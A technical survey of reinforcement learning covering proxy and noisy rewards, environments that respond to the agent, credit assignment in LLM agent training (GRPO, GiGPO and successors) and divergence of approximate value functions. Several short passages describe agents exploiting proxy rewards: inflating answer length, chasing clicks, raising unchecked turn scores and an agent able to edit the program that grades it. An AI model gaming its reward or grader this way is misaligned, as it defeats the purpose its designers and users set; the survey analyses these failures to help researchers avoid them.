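# Reinforcement learning with noisy or proxy rewards in environments that respond to the agent

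## The learning problem and the assumptions behind it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. After each action, the agent receives a number and adjusts its behaviour to make larger numbers more likely, without being told which action was right. Engineers use the method to control robots, time traffic lights, choose what a website recommends and train language models. Classical theory guarantees that, under certain conditions, an agent with enough experience will find the best way to behave. That guarantee is useful only if the reward measures what the designer wants and the environment's rules stay the same while the agent learns. Both assumptions often fail outside games and simulators.

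### States, actions and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent observes a state s, which describes the situation, and picks an action a. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state will be s′, and a reward rule r(s, a) gives the number the agent receives. The agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s.

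A state is Markov if it contains all the information from the past that is relevant to what happens next. Listing states and actions does not guarantee this. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the list omits something needed for prediction, the agent is solving a different problem from the one its designers intended.

The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of rewards from now on with later ones discounted:

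G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) interpret it as the chance that the process continues for another step, so the agent effectively plans over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

Two value functions describe how good a policy is. V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The values of neighbouring states constrain one another, because a return is one reward plus the discounted return from the next state. For the best policy this gives Bellman's equation, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents as the starting point for the main learning rules:

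V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states.

The best policy can depend on the discount factor γ, the weight placed on future reward. Suppose a machine has two states, good and worn. In the good state, the operator can run it gently, which earns 6 and leaves it good, or hard, which earns 10 and leaves it worn. A worn machine spends one step in repair, earns nothing and comes back good. If γ is 0.9 and the policy is always to run gently, V(good) = 6 + 0.9 × V(good), so V(good) = 60, and V(worn) = 0 + 0.9 × 60 = 54. One hard run followed by gentle running has the value Q(good, hard) = 10 + 0.9 × 54 = 58.6. The advantage of the hard run, which is its value minus the state's value under the policy, is therefore −1.4, and gentle running is the best policy. At γ = 0.5, gentle running is worth 12 and a single hard run is worth 10 +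 0.5 × 6 = 13, so running hard is better. The crossover is at γ = 2/3.

Unlike the operator in this example, a learning agent usually does not know the rules, so it uses one of several algorithms to estimate the values from experience. Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, states that such algorithms converge to the optimal values under two assumptions, that rewards stay within fixed bounds and that neither the transition rule nor the reward rule changes over time. An environment whose rules stay fixed is called stationary. The agent also has to return to the same states and actions many times, because each visit gives only one sample.

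These conditions sometimes hold. In 2022 an agent beat champion human drivers at the racing game Gran Turismo, after its developers had trained it entirely in simulation and then stopped updating it. Gazi and colleagues attribute the success partly to an accurate simulator that allowed practice on a very large scale, and they note that the core of the problem hardly changed from race to race. They contrast this with HeartSteps, a phone-based system that decides when to send people walking suggestions. Its developers have deployed it to sedentary adults in the American Midwest, twice to adults with hypertension in the Northwest, and to adults with obesity in the Southwest, updating it along the way. Each person supplies little data, and what worked for one group may not work for the next.

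### Where the reward comes from

Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Murphy remarks that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". A designer's first practical difficulty is producing that signal.

One way to get a reward is to measure something, such as clicks, distance covered or blood pressure. The quantity the designer cares about is often not available when the agent chooses an action. In Gazi and colleagues' example, the goal is a person's cardiovascular health after six months, which is known far too late to guide today's walking suggestion, so statisticians construct a substitute from short-term outcomes.

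A designer can also write a reward formula by hand, for instance one that gives points for progress and subtracts them for wasted fuel. Such formulas can go wrong in simple ways. In Murphy's illustration, a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

When no formula can adequately define the reward, people can judge examples of behaviour, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Language-model developers use this method widely. They also use verifiers, which are programs or models that mark a response as correct (1) or incorrect (0), for instance by running tests on a piece of code.

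Any of these sources may also make it less accurate to assume that reward depends only on the current state and action. Murphy gives the example of the instruction "shear the sheep to obtain wool" in the video game Minecraft. One frame is seldom enough to tell whether a player has done this, and the reward model developed with the MineDojo simulator scores the last several frames together.

### Noise, systematic error and proxies

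The true reward is the one the designer intends, and the agent may never observe it. The reward the agent receives can differ from the true reward in different ways.

Given the true reward, random error does not depend on what the agent did. Suppose an annotator scores good answers 1 and bad ones 0, but hits the wrong key one time in ten, whatever the answer. Good answers then score 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.1. The gap is smaller, but good answers still score higher, so with enough data the agent will still find the better behaviour. Systematic error depends on some feature of the situation or of the agent's behaviour. For example, if an annotator marks long answers up, the agent can learn to raise its score by writing at length.

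A proxy reward measures something other than the true reward, however precise the measurement is. For example, a thermometer accurate to a hundredth of a degree is still a proxy for whether the people in a room are comfortable. Where a proxy and the true reward rank two behaviours differently, the error is systematic, and a better instrument will not remove it.

In a hypothetical example, an agent in a news app shows each visitor one of two articles and receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Article A has a true value of 1 to the reader, and readers click on it 30% of the time. Article B has a true value of 0.2, and readers click on it 50% of the time. There is only one state, so the agent only has to estimate the two click rates and show the article with the higher one.

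Whether a particular visitor clicks is largely luck, but averaging over many showings removes most of this noise. The standard error of an estimated click rate p after n showings is √(p(1 − p)/n). For these articles that is about 0.05 after 100 showings and 0.005 after 10,000, while the true rates differ by 0.2. After ten showings of each article, A has the higher estimated rate about one time in eight. After 100 showings of each, A leads or ties about one time in 500, and after 10,000 the probability is negligible. A is the right article but leads only through noise, so more data makes the agent more confident in the wrong one.

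Over 10,000 visitors, the policy of showing B collects about 2,000 more clicks than showing A but delivers 8,000 fewer units of true value. This loss can't be detected from the click log. Detecting it requires a different measurement, such as asking readers a week later which article they were glad to have read.

### Four ways an environment can change

People say that "the environment changes" about at least four different situations, and the remedies differ.

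An ordinary MDP already covers the mildest case, in which the state changes under fixed rules. The machine above, for example, wears out and comes back from repair, but the rules for wear and repair stay the same.

The environment's rules may also change independently of the agent. Padakandla describes an agent that sets the green-light times at a road junction. Traffic varies with the hour and with events in the city, so the same green-light time leaves queues of different lengths. Researchers model such changes as abrupt or gradual. The test environment *Forager* (2026) covers the common method of switching reward functions each time a set number of steps has passed. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) smoothly varies a hidden parameter on which the transition probabilities depend.

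The problem changes when the rules respond to the agent. In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) distinguish "passive" change, which is independent of the agent's actions, from "active" change, which depends on them, and allow for hybrids. The clearest case is a group of agents that all learn at once, since each agent changes the others' environment as it improves. An environment is performative if its transition or reward rules depend on the deployed policy, as when drivers discover that a junction favours the main road and start to use it.

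Finally, the evaluator or the measuring device may respond to the agent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that recommender systems generally take their reward from engagement such as clicks, and that each click reflects the user's preferences, beliefs and mood at that moment. The system's earlier recommendations may have helped shape all three, so the same recommendation can earn a different reward once the user has changed. The same problem arises more directly when the agent can edit the program that grades it.

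Suppose the news app's environment responds to the agent, so that each showing of B raises the chance of a click on its next showing by 0.01 percentage points, up to a ceiling of 80%. After 3,000 showings the click rate has reached 80%, but the average over all those showings is about 65%. The usual formula gives that average a standard error of less than 1 percentage point, yet it is 15 points below the current rate. This error doesn't change the choice here, because B was already ahead. But when the quantity being estimated is changing, a small standard error is little evidence that the estimate is close to the current value.

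The developers also cannot tell from the log which kind of change is under way. The app shows B almost all the time, so the number of showings increases steadily with time, and a rise caused by showing B looks the same as a fashion that would have come anyway. To tell them apart, the developers would have to withhold B from some readers. Even then, they would not know whether readers had come to think better of B or had picked up a habit of clicking on something they value no more than before, because both would produce the same clicks.

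### Does a larger state restore fixed rules?

A standard reply is that the rules of a changing environment only seem to change because the state leaves out the cause of the change. If the state includes that cause, the rules are fixed.

The reply is formally correct. If the state in the news app includes n, the number of times the app has shown B, then the click rate is a fixed function of n, showing B moves the state from n to n + 1, and Bellman's equation applies as before. More generally, Khetarpal and colleagues state that if transitions and rewards depend on time, adding time to the state gives an equivalent problem with stationary rules, though the agent does not observe the whole state. Gazi and colleagues note that taking the entire history as the state always guarantees the Markov property, but that this state may be far too large to use.

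The larger state restores the assumption of fixed rules but leaves the reward as wrong as before, and the agent may now be better placed to exploit it. Suppose B's click rate had started at 20%, below A's 30%. An agent that ignored n would usually settle on A, the better article. Once n is in the state, an agent that plans over more than roughly 1,000 showings earns more clicks overall by showing B from the start. It gets fewer clicks until B's rate matches A's, then more as B's rate climbs towards 80%. Much the same holds for a changing evaluator. Carroll and colleagues prove that adding the history to the state turns their problem into an ordinary MDP, but only after somebody has decided whose evaluation, at what time, should count.

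The agent may also be unable to observe the variable that belongs in the state. For example, a developer can count showings but can't tell what readers saw in other apps that morning. *Forager* classes unannounced changes of reward as a form of partial observability for this reason. The theoretically optimal response is to maintain a probability for every possible hidden state and act on those probabilities, but Murphy notes that solving such problems exactly is computationally very hard for any method. Designers instead use approximations. They give the agent its last few observations, which loses anything older, or use a neural network with memory, which is often effective but does not usually lead the agent to plan actions to find out what is hidden.

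The other obstacle is that some states never recur, even when the agent sees everything. The count n only goes up, so the state "B has had 1,500 showings" occurs once in the life of the app. It yields one click or none, which is almost no evidence about a click rate. States that include a calendar date or a full history don't recur either. Convergence results that rely on repeated visits don't apply to any of these states.

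Learning then depends on some link between one state and the next. Khetarpal and colleagues observe that arbitrary change leaves no consistent signal to learn from, and that researchers therefore assume some structure, commonly that the rules change at a bounded speed or stay constant between occasional jumps. The bounded-speed assumption holds in the news app, so the agent can average over recent showings. An average of the last 100 showings of B trails the current rate by only 0.005 but has a standard error near 0.05. Averaging the last 1,000 showings reduces the standard error to about 0.015 but increases the lag to 0.05.

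## Delayed rewards: from checkers programs to language-model agents

A reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it, even when the environment's rules stay fixed and the reward measures the right thing. A checkers player learns the result at the end of the game and has to work out which of several dozen moves decided it.

### Credit in a game of checkers

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The program scored a board position by adding up weighted features, such as the balance of pieces. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach and worked backwards from those scores to the best option.

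Samuel's program learned by comparing the score it had saved at its previous move with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current position. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had raised the earlier score. It could therefore learn at every move, without waiting for the game to end.

The program ignored small differences between the two scores, and Samuel found that it still gave positions that allowed a spectacular move the credit that belonged to the positions that had prepared it. He extended the comparison further back until the difference was large enough to count, and acknowledged that it might now reach back too far. In 28 games before this and several other changes, the learning program won 16 and lost 12 against an opponent program that sometimes copied its weights. In the first 28 games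 afterwards it won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, though Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable.

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called this difficulty the credit-assignment problem. If winning a game takes a million decisions, he asked, can each decision have a millionth of the credit? He thought this could work only where the decisions were largely independent.

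### Learning from the next prediction

Samuel's comparison works because a later prediction is usually better informed than an earlier one. Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) developed this idea into a general method, temporal-difference (TD) learning. His example is a forecaster who predicts the chance of rain on Saturday each day of the week. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, TD learning immediately raises the prediction for days like Monday, whereas a conventional method waits for Saturday's weather before making any change.

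For an agent that earns rewards, the rule follows from the definition of value. Under a given policy, V(s) is the average of r + γV(s′), where r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. The agent doesn't know that average, but each step gives it one sample, so it moves its estimate part of the way towards the sample:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The step size α is between 0 and 1, and the quantity in brackets is the TD error. Bootstrapping means correcting one estimate with another in this way.

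Suppose a task always passes through states A, B and C and then pays 1. Let γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and start all values at 0. In the first run only V(C) changes, to 0.5. In the second run V(B) rises to 0.25 and V(C) to 0.75. V(A) first changes in the third run, to 0.125. The reward takes three runs to affect the value of a state three steps before it, and this delay is a drawback when tasks are long.

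Sutton argues that temporal-difference (TD) learning can be faster than learning only from final results. In his example, a game position has led to defeat 90% of the time. A player reaches a new position that leads to this bad one, but happens to win. A method that learns only from final results treats the new position as a winning one. TD learning gives it a value close to that of the bad position, which is a better estimate because it draws on all the earlier games. However, if the bad position's value were wrong, the new position's value would be wrong too.

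### Q-learning and the conditions for its guarantee

The TD rule evaluates a policy but does not improve it. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the value of each action under the best policy. After taking action a in state s, the agent sets

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

In the machine example from the previous section, a gentle run earns 6, while a hard run earns 10 but puts the machine in repair for the next step. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and start every estimate at 0. After one hard run, Q(good, hard) = 0.5 × 10 = 5. After the repair, Q(worn, repair) = 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.25. After a gentle run, Q(good, gentle) = 0.5 × (6 + 0.9 × 5) = 5.25. The correct values are 60 for gentle and 58.6 for hard, so the estimates now rank the two correctly, but only because the hard run came first. If the gentle run had come first, its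 estimate would have been 3, and hard running would have led with 5.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent stores a separate estimate for each pair.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number.
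- The rewards stay within fixed bounds, and γ is below 1.
- The transition probabilities and the mean reward for each pair never change.

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) relaxed the condition on rewards in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*. Their proof requires only that the variance be bounded, so the rewards can have normally distributed noise, for example.

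A step size of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies the condition on step sizes. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent can always correct early mistakes. The sum of squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, converges to about 1.64, so the effect of noise shrinks to zero. With a constant step size of 0.1, an estimate of a fixed mean keeps fluctuating, with about 5% of the variance of a single reward.

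Under these conditions, zero-mean noise in the reward doesn't change the values the estimates converge to, because those values depend only on the mean reward for each state and action. Systematic error shifts that mean, so the agent converges to the best policy for the wrong reward.

### What noise costs before the limit

Suppose each reward carries independent noise with variance s². Discounting multiplies the noise from k steps ahead by γᵏ, and so multiplies its variance by γ²ᵏ. The noise in a full return therefore has variance

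s² (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = s² / (1 − γ²)

which is about 5.3 s² at γ = 0.9 and 50 s² at γ = 0.99.

Running the machine gently gives a return that is only 1.4 higher. If each payment has noise with a standard deviation of 10, an operator who compares average full returns needs about 2,150 returns per option before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Without the noise, one return per option would be enough.

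Bootstrapping reduces this variance. For a given V, the target r + γV(s′) contains fresh noise from only one step, so the variance of that noise is s². In exchange, the target contains γ times the error in V(s′). The agent can also add up n real rewards before it turns to its estimate. Jaakkola and colleagues show that a larger n generally means less bias and more variance. At γ = 0.99 the exchange looks like this:

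| Real rewards before the estimate | Variance of the noise | Error in V that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 s² | 99% |
| 10 | 9.2 s² | 90% |
| 100 | 43.5 s² | 37% |
| Full return | 50.3 s² | none |

Sutton's TD(λ) method averages over all these choices, and its parameter λ sets how much weight the longer sums receive. Repeated updates gradually remove the bias when the agent stores a separate value for each state, but the bias may persist when a neural network estimates the values.

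### Adjusting the policy directly

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, took a different route. His REINFORCE rule needs no value estimates and changes the policy's parameters θ after each action by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∂ ln π(a | s) / ∂θ

The derivative gives the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. A reward above the baseline b moves θ in that direction, and a reward below b moves it the opposite way. Williams proved that the average change follows the gradient of expected reward if b does not depend on the action the agent has just taken and the environment's rules stay fixed.

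Suppose two actions give rewards of 6 and 5. The policy picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is currently 0.5, so the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. With α = 0.1 and no baseline, θ changes by +0.3 after the first action and by −0.25 after the second. The average change of +0.025 is in the right direction, but the individual steps are at least ten times as large and have opposite signs. With a baseline of 5.5, θ rises by 0.025 whichever action the agent takes, so the average change is the same and the variance is zero.

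Williams also gave a version for tasks with a single reward at the end. It multiplies r − b by the sum of the derivatives from every step, so every action in a run gets the same credit. This is correct on average, because an action that helps appears more often in successful runs. But a single successful run reinforces the bad moves in it along with the good ones.

### From PPO to GRPO

V(s) is a natural baseline because the return minus V(s) estimates the advantage. Actor-critic methods learn an estimate of V, called the critic, alongside the policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017, as a widely used actor-critic method. OpenAI used PPO in 2022 to train InstructGPT on human preferences.

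PPO limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. For each action, it takes the ratio ρ of the action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the estimated advantage and "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. In a language model the actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective grows as a token's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12, and a further rise adds nothing. With a negative advantage, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.08.

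Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from 2024, keeps the clipping but drops the critic. As *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) explains, it estimates the baseline from a group of runs on the same task. If run i earns a total reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's R) / (standard deviation of the group's R)

*Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the small constant that developers add to the standard deviation so that the divisor is never zero. If a verifier marks two of eight answers correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives correct answers an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage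 is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

The formula differs from REINFORCE in two ways. The group mean includes the answer's own mark, so the baseline depends on the action. On its own, this would only make the average update one-eighth smaller in a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it gives rare successes extra weight. If the verifier accepts only one answer in eight, that answer gets +2.65, even if it is wrong and was accepted by mistake. *ARLArena* (2026) gives a general version of the formula in which a fixed constant can replace the standard deviation.

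### One mark for a whole run

GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter runs. A model's answer to a maths problem may be from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens long. An agent that browses the web or repairs software may take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and the environment responds after each one. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty.

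Suppose a run has 30 turns and only the tool call at turn 3 matters. The right call leads to success 60% of the time and the wrong call 20%, and the policy picks each half the time. Then 40% of runs succeed, so with a large group GRPO gives every turn an advantage of about +1.22 in a successful run and −0.82 in a failed one. The right call averages +0.41 and the wrong call −0.41. These averages have the correct sign, but 40% of the runs with the right call fail, and GRPO penalises the call in those runs. In a batch of eight runs, about four contain the right call, and the standard error of their average advantage is about 0.5, which is larger than the expected average of 0.41. The other 29 turns also receive updates, which cancel out only over many runs.

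The marks in this example are exact, and the variance comes from everything else that happens in a run, so a better verifier would not remove it. Bootstrapping is the classical remedy, but Yang and colleagues find that nearly all language-model methods learn from full returns and that bootstrapped credit is still largely unexplored.

### Comparing actions from the same state

One way to give credit to individual turns is to find places where several runs did different things in the same situation. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization*, or GiGPO, does this with runs that the developers have already collected. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) illustrates it with WebShop, a simulated online shop. Several runs reach the same page of search results and continue differently. GiGPO computes the discounted return that followed each action and normalises it within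 that group. In the illustration, opening the first item ranks above opening the second, and both rank above going to the next page. *SIRI* (2026) writes the combined advantage as

A = A(run) + ω A(step)

where A(run) is GRPO's advantage and ω sets the weight of the local comparison.

Two papers from February 2026 criticise this grouping for opposite reasons. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) argues that it is too loose. Two runs may reach the same page by different routes, and because an agent's prompt includes its history, comparing them can bias the advantage estimate. Grouping only runs with identical histories would remove this bias, but few runs match exactly, and small groups can destabilise training. The paper therefore forms groups at several levels of shared history and combines their advantages with adaptive weights.

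*Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) argues that the grouping is too strict. Exact matching can leave an action alone in its group, so its return equals the group mean and its local advantage is zero. The paper's method also counts similar states, weighted by their similarity. It reports consistent improvements, mainly on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Looser matching again trades variance for bias, since it averages over more runs but compares actions taken from states with different prospects.

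*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) returns to temporal differences. It links the groups of matching states into a graph and credits an action with the gain in value from one state to the next. When γ = 1 and the only reward comes at the end, that gain corresponds to the one-step TD error. The paper proves that this method can reduce the variance of the advantage compared with GRPO when a group has more than one member. As in Sutton's game, an error in the next state's value causes an error in the action's credit.

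### Critics, branches and replays

*TreeHCA* (2026) argues that matching states in existing runs may not be enough, because ordinary runs may contain too few alternatives at the decisive moments. Its method branches a run into several continuations and credits a turn according to how those continuations end. It also corrects for how it chose which branches to extend.

*VETTA* (2026) brings back the critic, training it to estimate separate values for turns and for tokens, and PPO uses both. To limit the computing resources needed, the critic keeps only the early layers of the pretrained model. The paper reports better agent performance, which is some evidence against dropping critics. *TRACE* (2026) instead divides a run at its tool calls, because each call changes the information available to the agent, and aims to give each segment a reward that remains tied to the verified outcome.

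Whether any of these methods credits the right turn depends on which turns affected the reward. Zhang shows that an experimenter can measure an action's effect if they can restore the exact situation before it, try an alternative and let both versions continue under the same conditions. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the effect. Feeding the same text back into the model isn't enough, because that doesn't restore the external environment or every hidden detail of the model's computation.

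Without such a replay, it may be impossible to determine even the sign of the credit. Zhang's proof can be illustrated with an agent that searches exactly when a hidden server setting is on, and succeeds in every run. It may be that searching always works and not searching fails only when the setting is on, or that not searching always works and searching fails only when the setting is off. If the setting is on half the time, searching raises the chance of success by one half in the first case and lowers it by one half in the second. Both cases produce the same logs, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

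Some methods ask a critic or another language model to score each turn. Zhang treats such scores as proxies unless researchers have checked them against real continuations or interventions. Of 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, 32 proposed ways to handle the difficulty of verifying intermediate steps. An agent trained on unchecked turn scores could learn to raise them without becoming more likely to finish the task, so scoring each turn to address delayed reward can introduce systematic error.

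Published comparisons do not establish which method assigns credit best. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that researchers still judge these methods largely by whether the agent completes the task. A method can raise the completion rate by exploring more widely or using more computation, even if it credits the wrong turns. Zhang declines to rank methods across papers because their experiments differ too much. Replaying a turn with a different action would test credit assignment more directly, but this is hard to do on a live website that has changed since the agent's visit.

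## Approximate value functions: when they diverge and when they mislead

Watkins and Dayan's guarantee for Q-learning requires a separate estimate for every state and action. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, far more than a program could store or visit. In problems this large, the agent uses an approximate value function, a formula or neural network that computes a value from a description of the state. Samuel's weighted checkers features were an early example. All states share the same weights, so an update after one position also changes the values of others. This lets the agent judge positions it has never seen, but correcting one value may make another less accurate.

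### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) recounts that board games had been a testing ground for machine learning since Samuel's time. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network trained by temporal-difference (TD) learning on backgammon games it played against itself. The program chose moves by comparing the network's estimates for the resulting positions. A later version, trained on about 1.5 million games, lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

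The result made the method look safe, although no one had proved that a neural network trained in this way would settle on good values. TD-Gammon also worked under favourable conditions, because it learned from positions that arose in its own play and the dice made those positions varied. Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, later proved that the weights in TD-Gammon's algorithm may oscillate but must stay within a bounded region. His proof applies to linear approximators, which output a weighted sum of features, so it does not cover TD-Gammon's own network.

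### Three ingredients of divergence

*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) showed that TD learning can fail on a problem with only a few states. Every reward in the example is zero and the approximator is linear, so setting all the weights to zero gives exactly the right values. Yet if the agent updates all the states equally often, the weights grow without limit.

A smaller example shows the mechanism. Two states have estimated values w and 2w, the first always leads to the second, and all rewards are zero. The agent updates only the first state. Its estimate is w and its target is γ × 2w, so the TD rule gives

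w ← w + α (2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 1, it reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates, although both states are worth 0. A smaller step size only slows the growth. Raising w by 1 raises the estimate by 1 and the target by 2γ, so each update widens the gap between them whenever γ is above 1/2.

The growth stops if the agent stores the two values separately, because updating the first then doesn't change the second. It also stops if the agent learns from full returns instead of bootstrapping, because the target is then 0 and each update multiplies w by 0.9.

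The remaining ingredient is off-policy data, whose mix of states differs from what the policy under evaluation would produce. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a close variant of the example in which the second state leads back to itself and γ is 0.99. An agent passes through the first state once and then stays in the second. The states have estimated values w and 2w, and each update of the second state reduces w by 4α(1 − γ)w, so about 25 of these updates cancel one update of the first. On-policy data includes enough updates of the second state to do this, but a dataset that contains mostly the first state does not.

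Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. Designers want all three because approximation makes large problems tractable, bootstrapping reduces variance, and off-policy learning lets the agent learn about one policy while following another. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) notes that this usually makes off-policy learning safer and more data-efficient.

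### What convergence does and does not guarantee

In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that TD learning with a linear approximator converges if the agent updates states as often as its policy visits them. Murphy cites this result to explain why on-policy learning is more stable. But the learned values may still be poor, because the proven bound allows one-step TD learning an error of up to 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best linear approximation, which is 100 times at γ = 0.99. Learning from full returns lowers this factor to 1. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear approximator that diverges even on on-policy data, so the convergence guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

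Value-based methods can also fail without diverging. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* lists methods for which researchers had found counterexamples. Some of these can oscillate forever between the best and worst possible policies, even as the learning rate decays.

According to Murphy, the divergence occurs because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise any fixed objective. The TD rule moves the estimate towards the target but ignores how changing the weights also changes the target. Baird proposed minimising the squared difference between estimate and target instead. In the two-state example this changes w by −α(2γ − 1)²w, so w shrinks by 6.4% per update when γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. However, when the next state is random, an unbiased update needs two independent samples of it, which an agent can seldom get outside a simulator. Later gradient TD methods avoid this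 requirement, but Yao (2023) notes in *Baird Counterexample is Solved* that the standard ones converge very slowly on Baird's problem.

### How DQN made the combination usable

In 2013 researchers at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from screen images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that DQN contains the whole triad: a neural network, bootstrapped targets and data from older policies. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) reported that DQN achieved more than 75% of a professional games tester's score in 29 of 49 games.

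DQN stored up to a million recent steps and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Successive frames are nearly identical, so random samples give the network more varied batches than the latest frames would. The 2015 version also computed its targets with a target network, a frozen copy of the Q-network refreshed every 10,000 updates. In the game Breakout, Mnih and colleagues measured scores of about 317 with both techniques, 241 with replay alone, 10 with the target network alone and 3 with neither.

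These techniques do not remove the cause of divergence. In the two-state example, a target network holds the target at 2γ times the old w. If γ = 0.9 and the copy stays frozen for long enough, w settles at 1.8 times its old value, and the next refresh repeats the process. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* obtains convergence with linear approximators, but only by also restricting the size of the weights. Replay makes the data more off-policy, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) observes. In its experiments with DQN-style agents, values rarely grew without limit but often exceeded the largest possible return.

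DQN also clipped rewards, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1. This let the developers use the same settings for games with very different scoring systems. With γ = 0.99, it also meant that no true value could exceed 100. But clipping changes the objective. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet earns 10 points and the first ghost earns 200, yet after clipping both are worth 1. An agent that can reach either two pellets or one ghost will prefer the pellets, scoring 20 points instead of 200. Learning the values of this proxy reward more accurately would not correct that preference.

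### How the maximum turns noise into optimism

Q-learning's target uses the highest estimated value in the next state. Suppose that state offers two actions, both worth 0, and that each estimate has an independent error of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 1 in three of the four equally likely cases and −1 in the fourth, so on average it is

(1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5

Each estimate is unbiased, but their maximum is not. With ten such actions, the average maximum is about 0.998.

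Bootstrapping passes this optimism back to earlier states. If every state offered two such actions with errors that never averaged out, the bias b would satisfy b = γ(b + 0.5), which gives 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and 49.5 at γ = 0.99. In a table that meets Watkins and Dayan's conditions, the errors shrink to zero, and so does the bias. The errors may persist in a neural network of limited size trained on limited data.

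Optimism does harm when it differs between actions, since equal optimism everywhere would leave their ranking unchanged. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.2 or move to the state with the two worthless actions. At γ = 0.9 it values the move at 0.45 on average, so it tends to move even though the guaranteed reward is better. Random errors in the estimates thus produce a systematic preference for states with more actions or noisier estimates. A similar selection effect contributes to the over-optimisation of learned reward models, because a policy trained on such a model favours answers that the model scores too highly.

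### Double Q-learning

Hado van Hasselt proposed Double Q-learning as a remedy in 2010. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, trained on different samples. It uses one set to choose the action that looks best and the other to evaluate it. In the example with two worthless actions, the errors in the two sets are independent, so the second set's evaluation of the chosen action is 0 on average.

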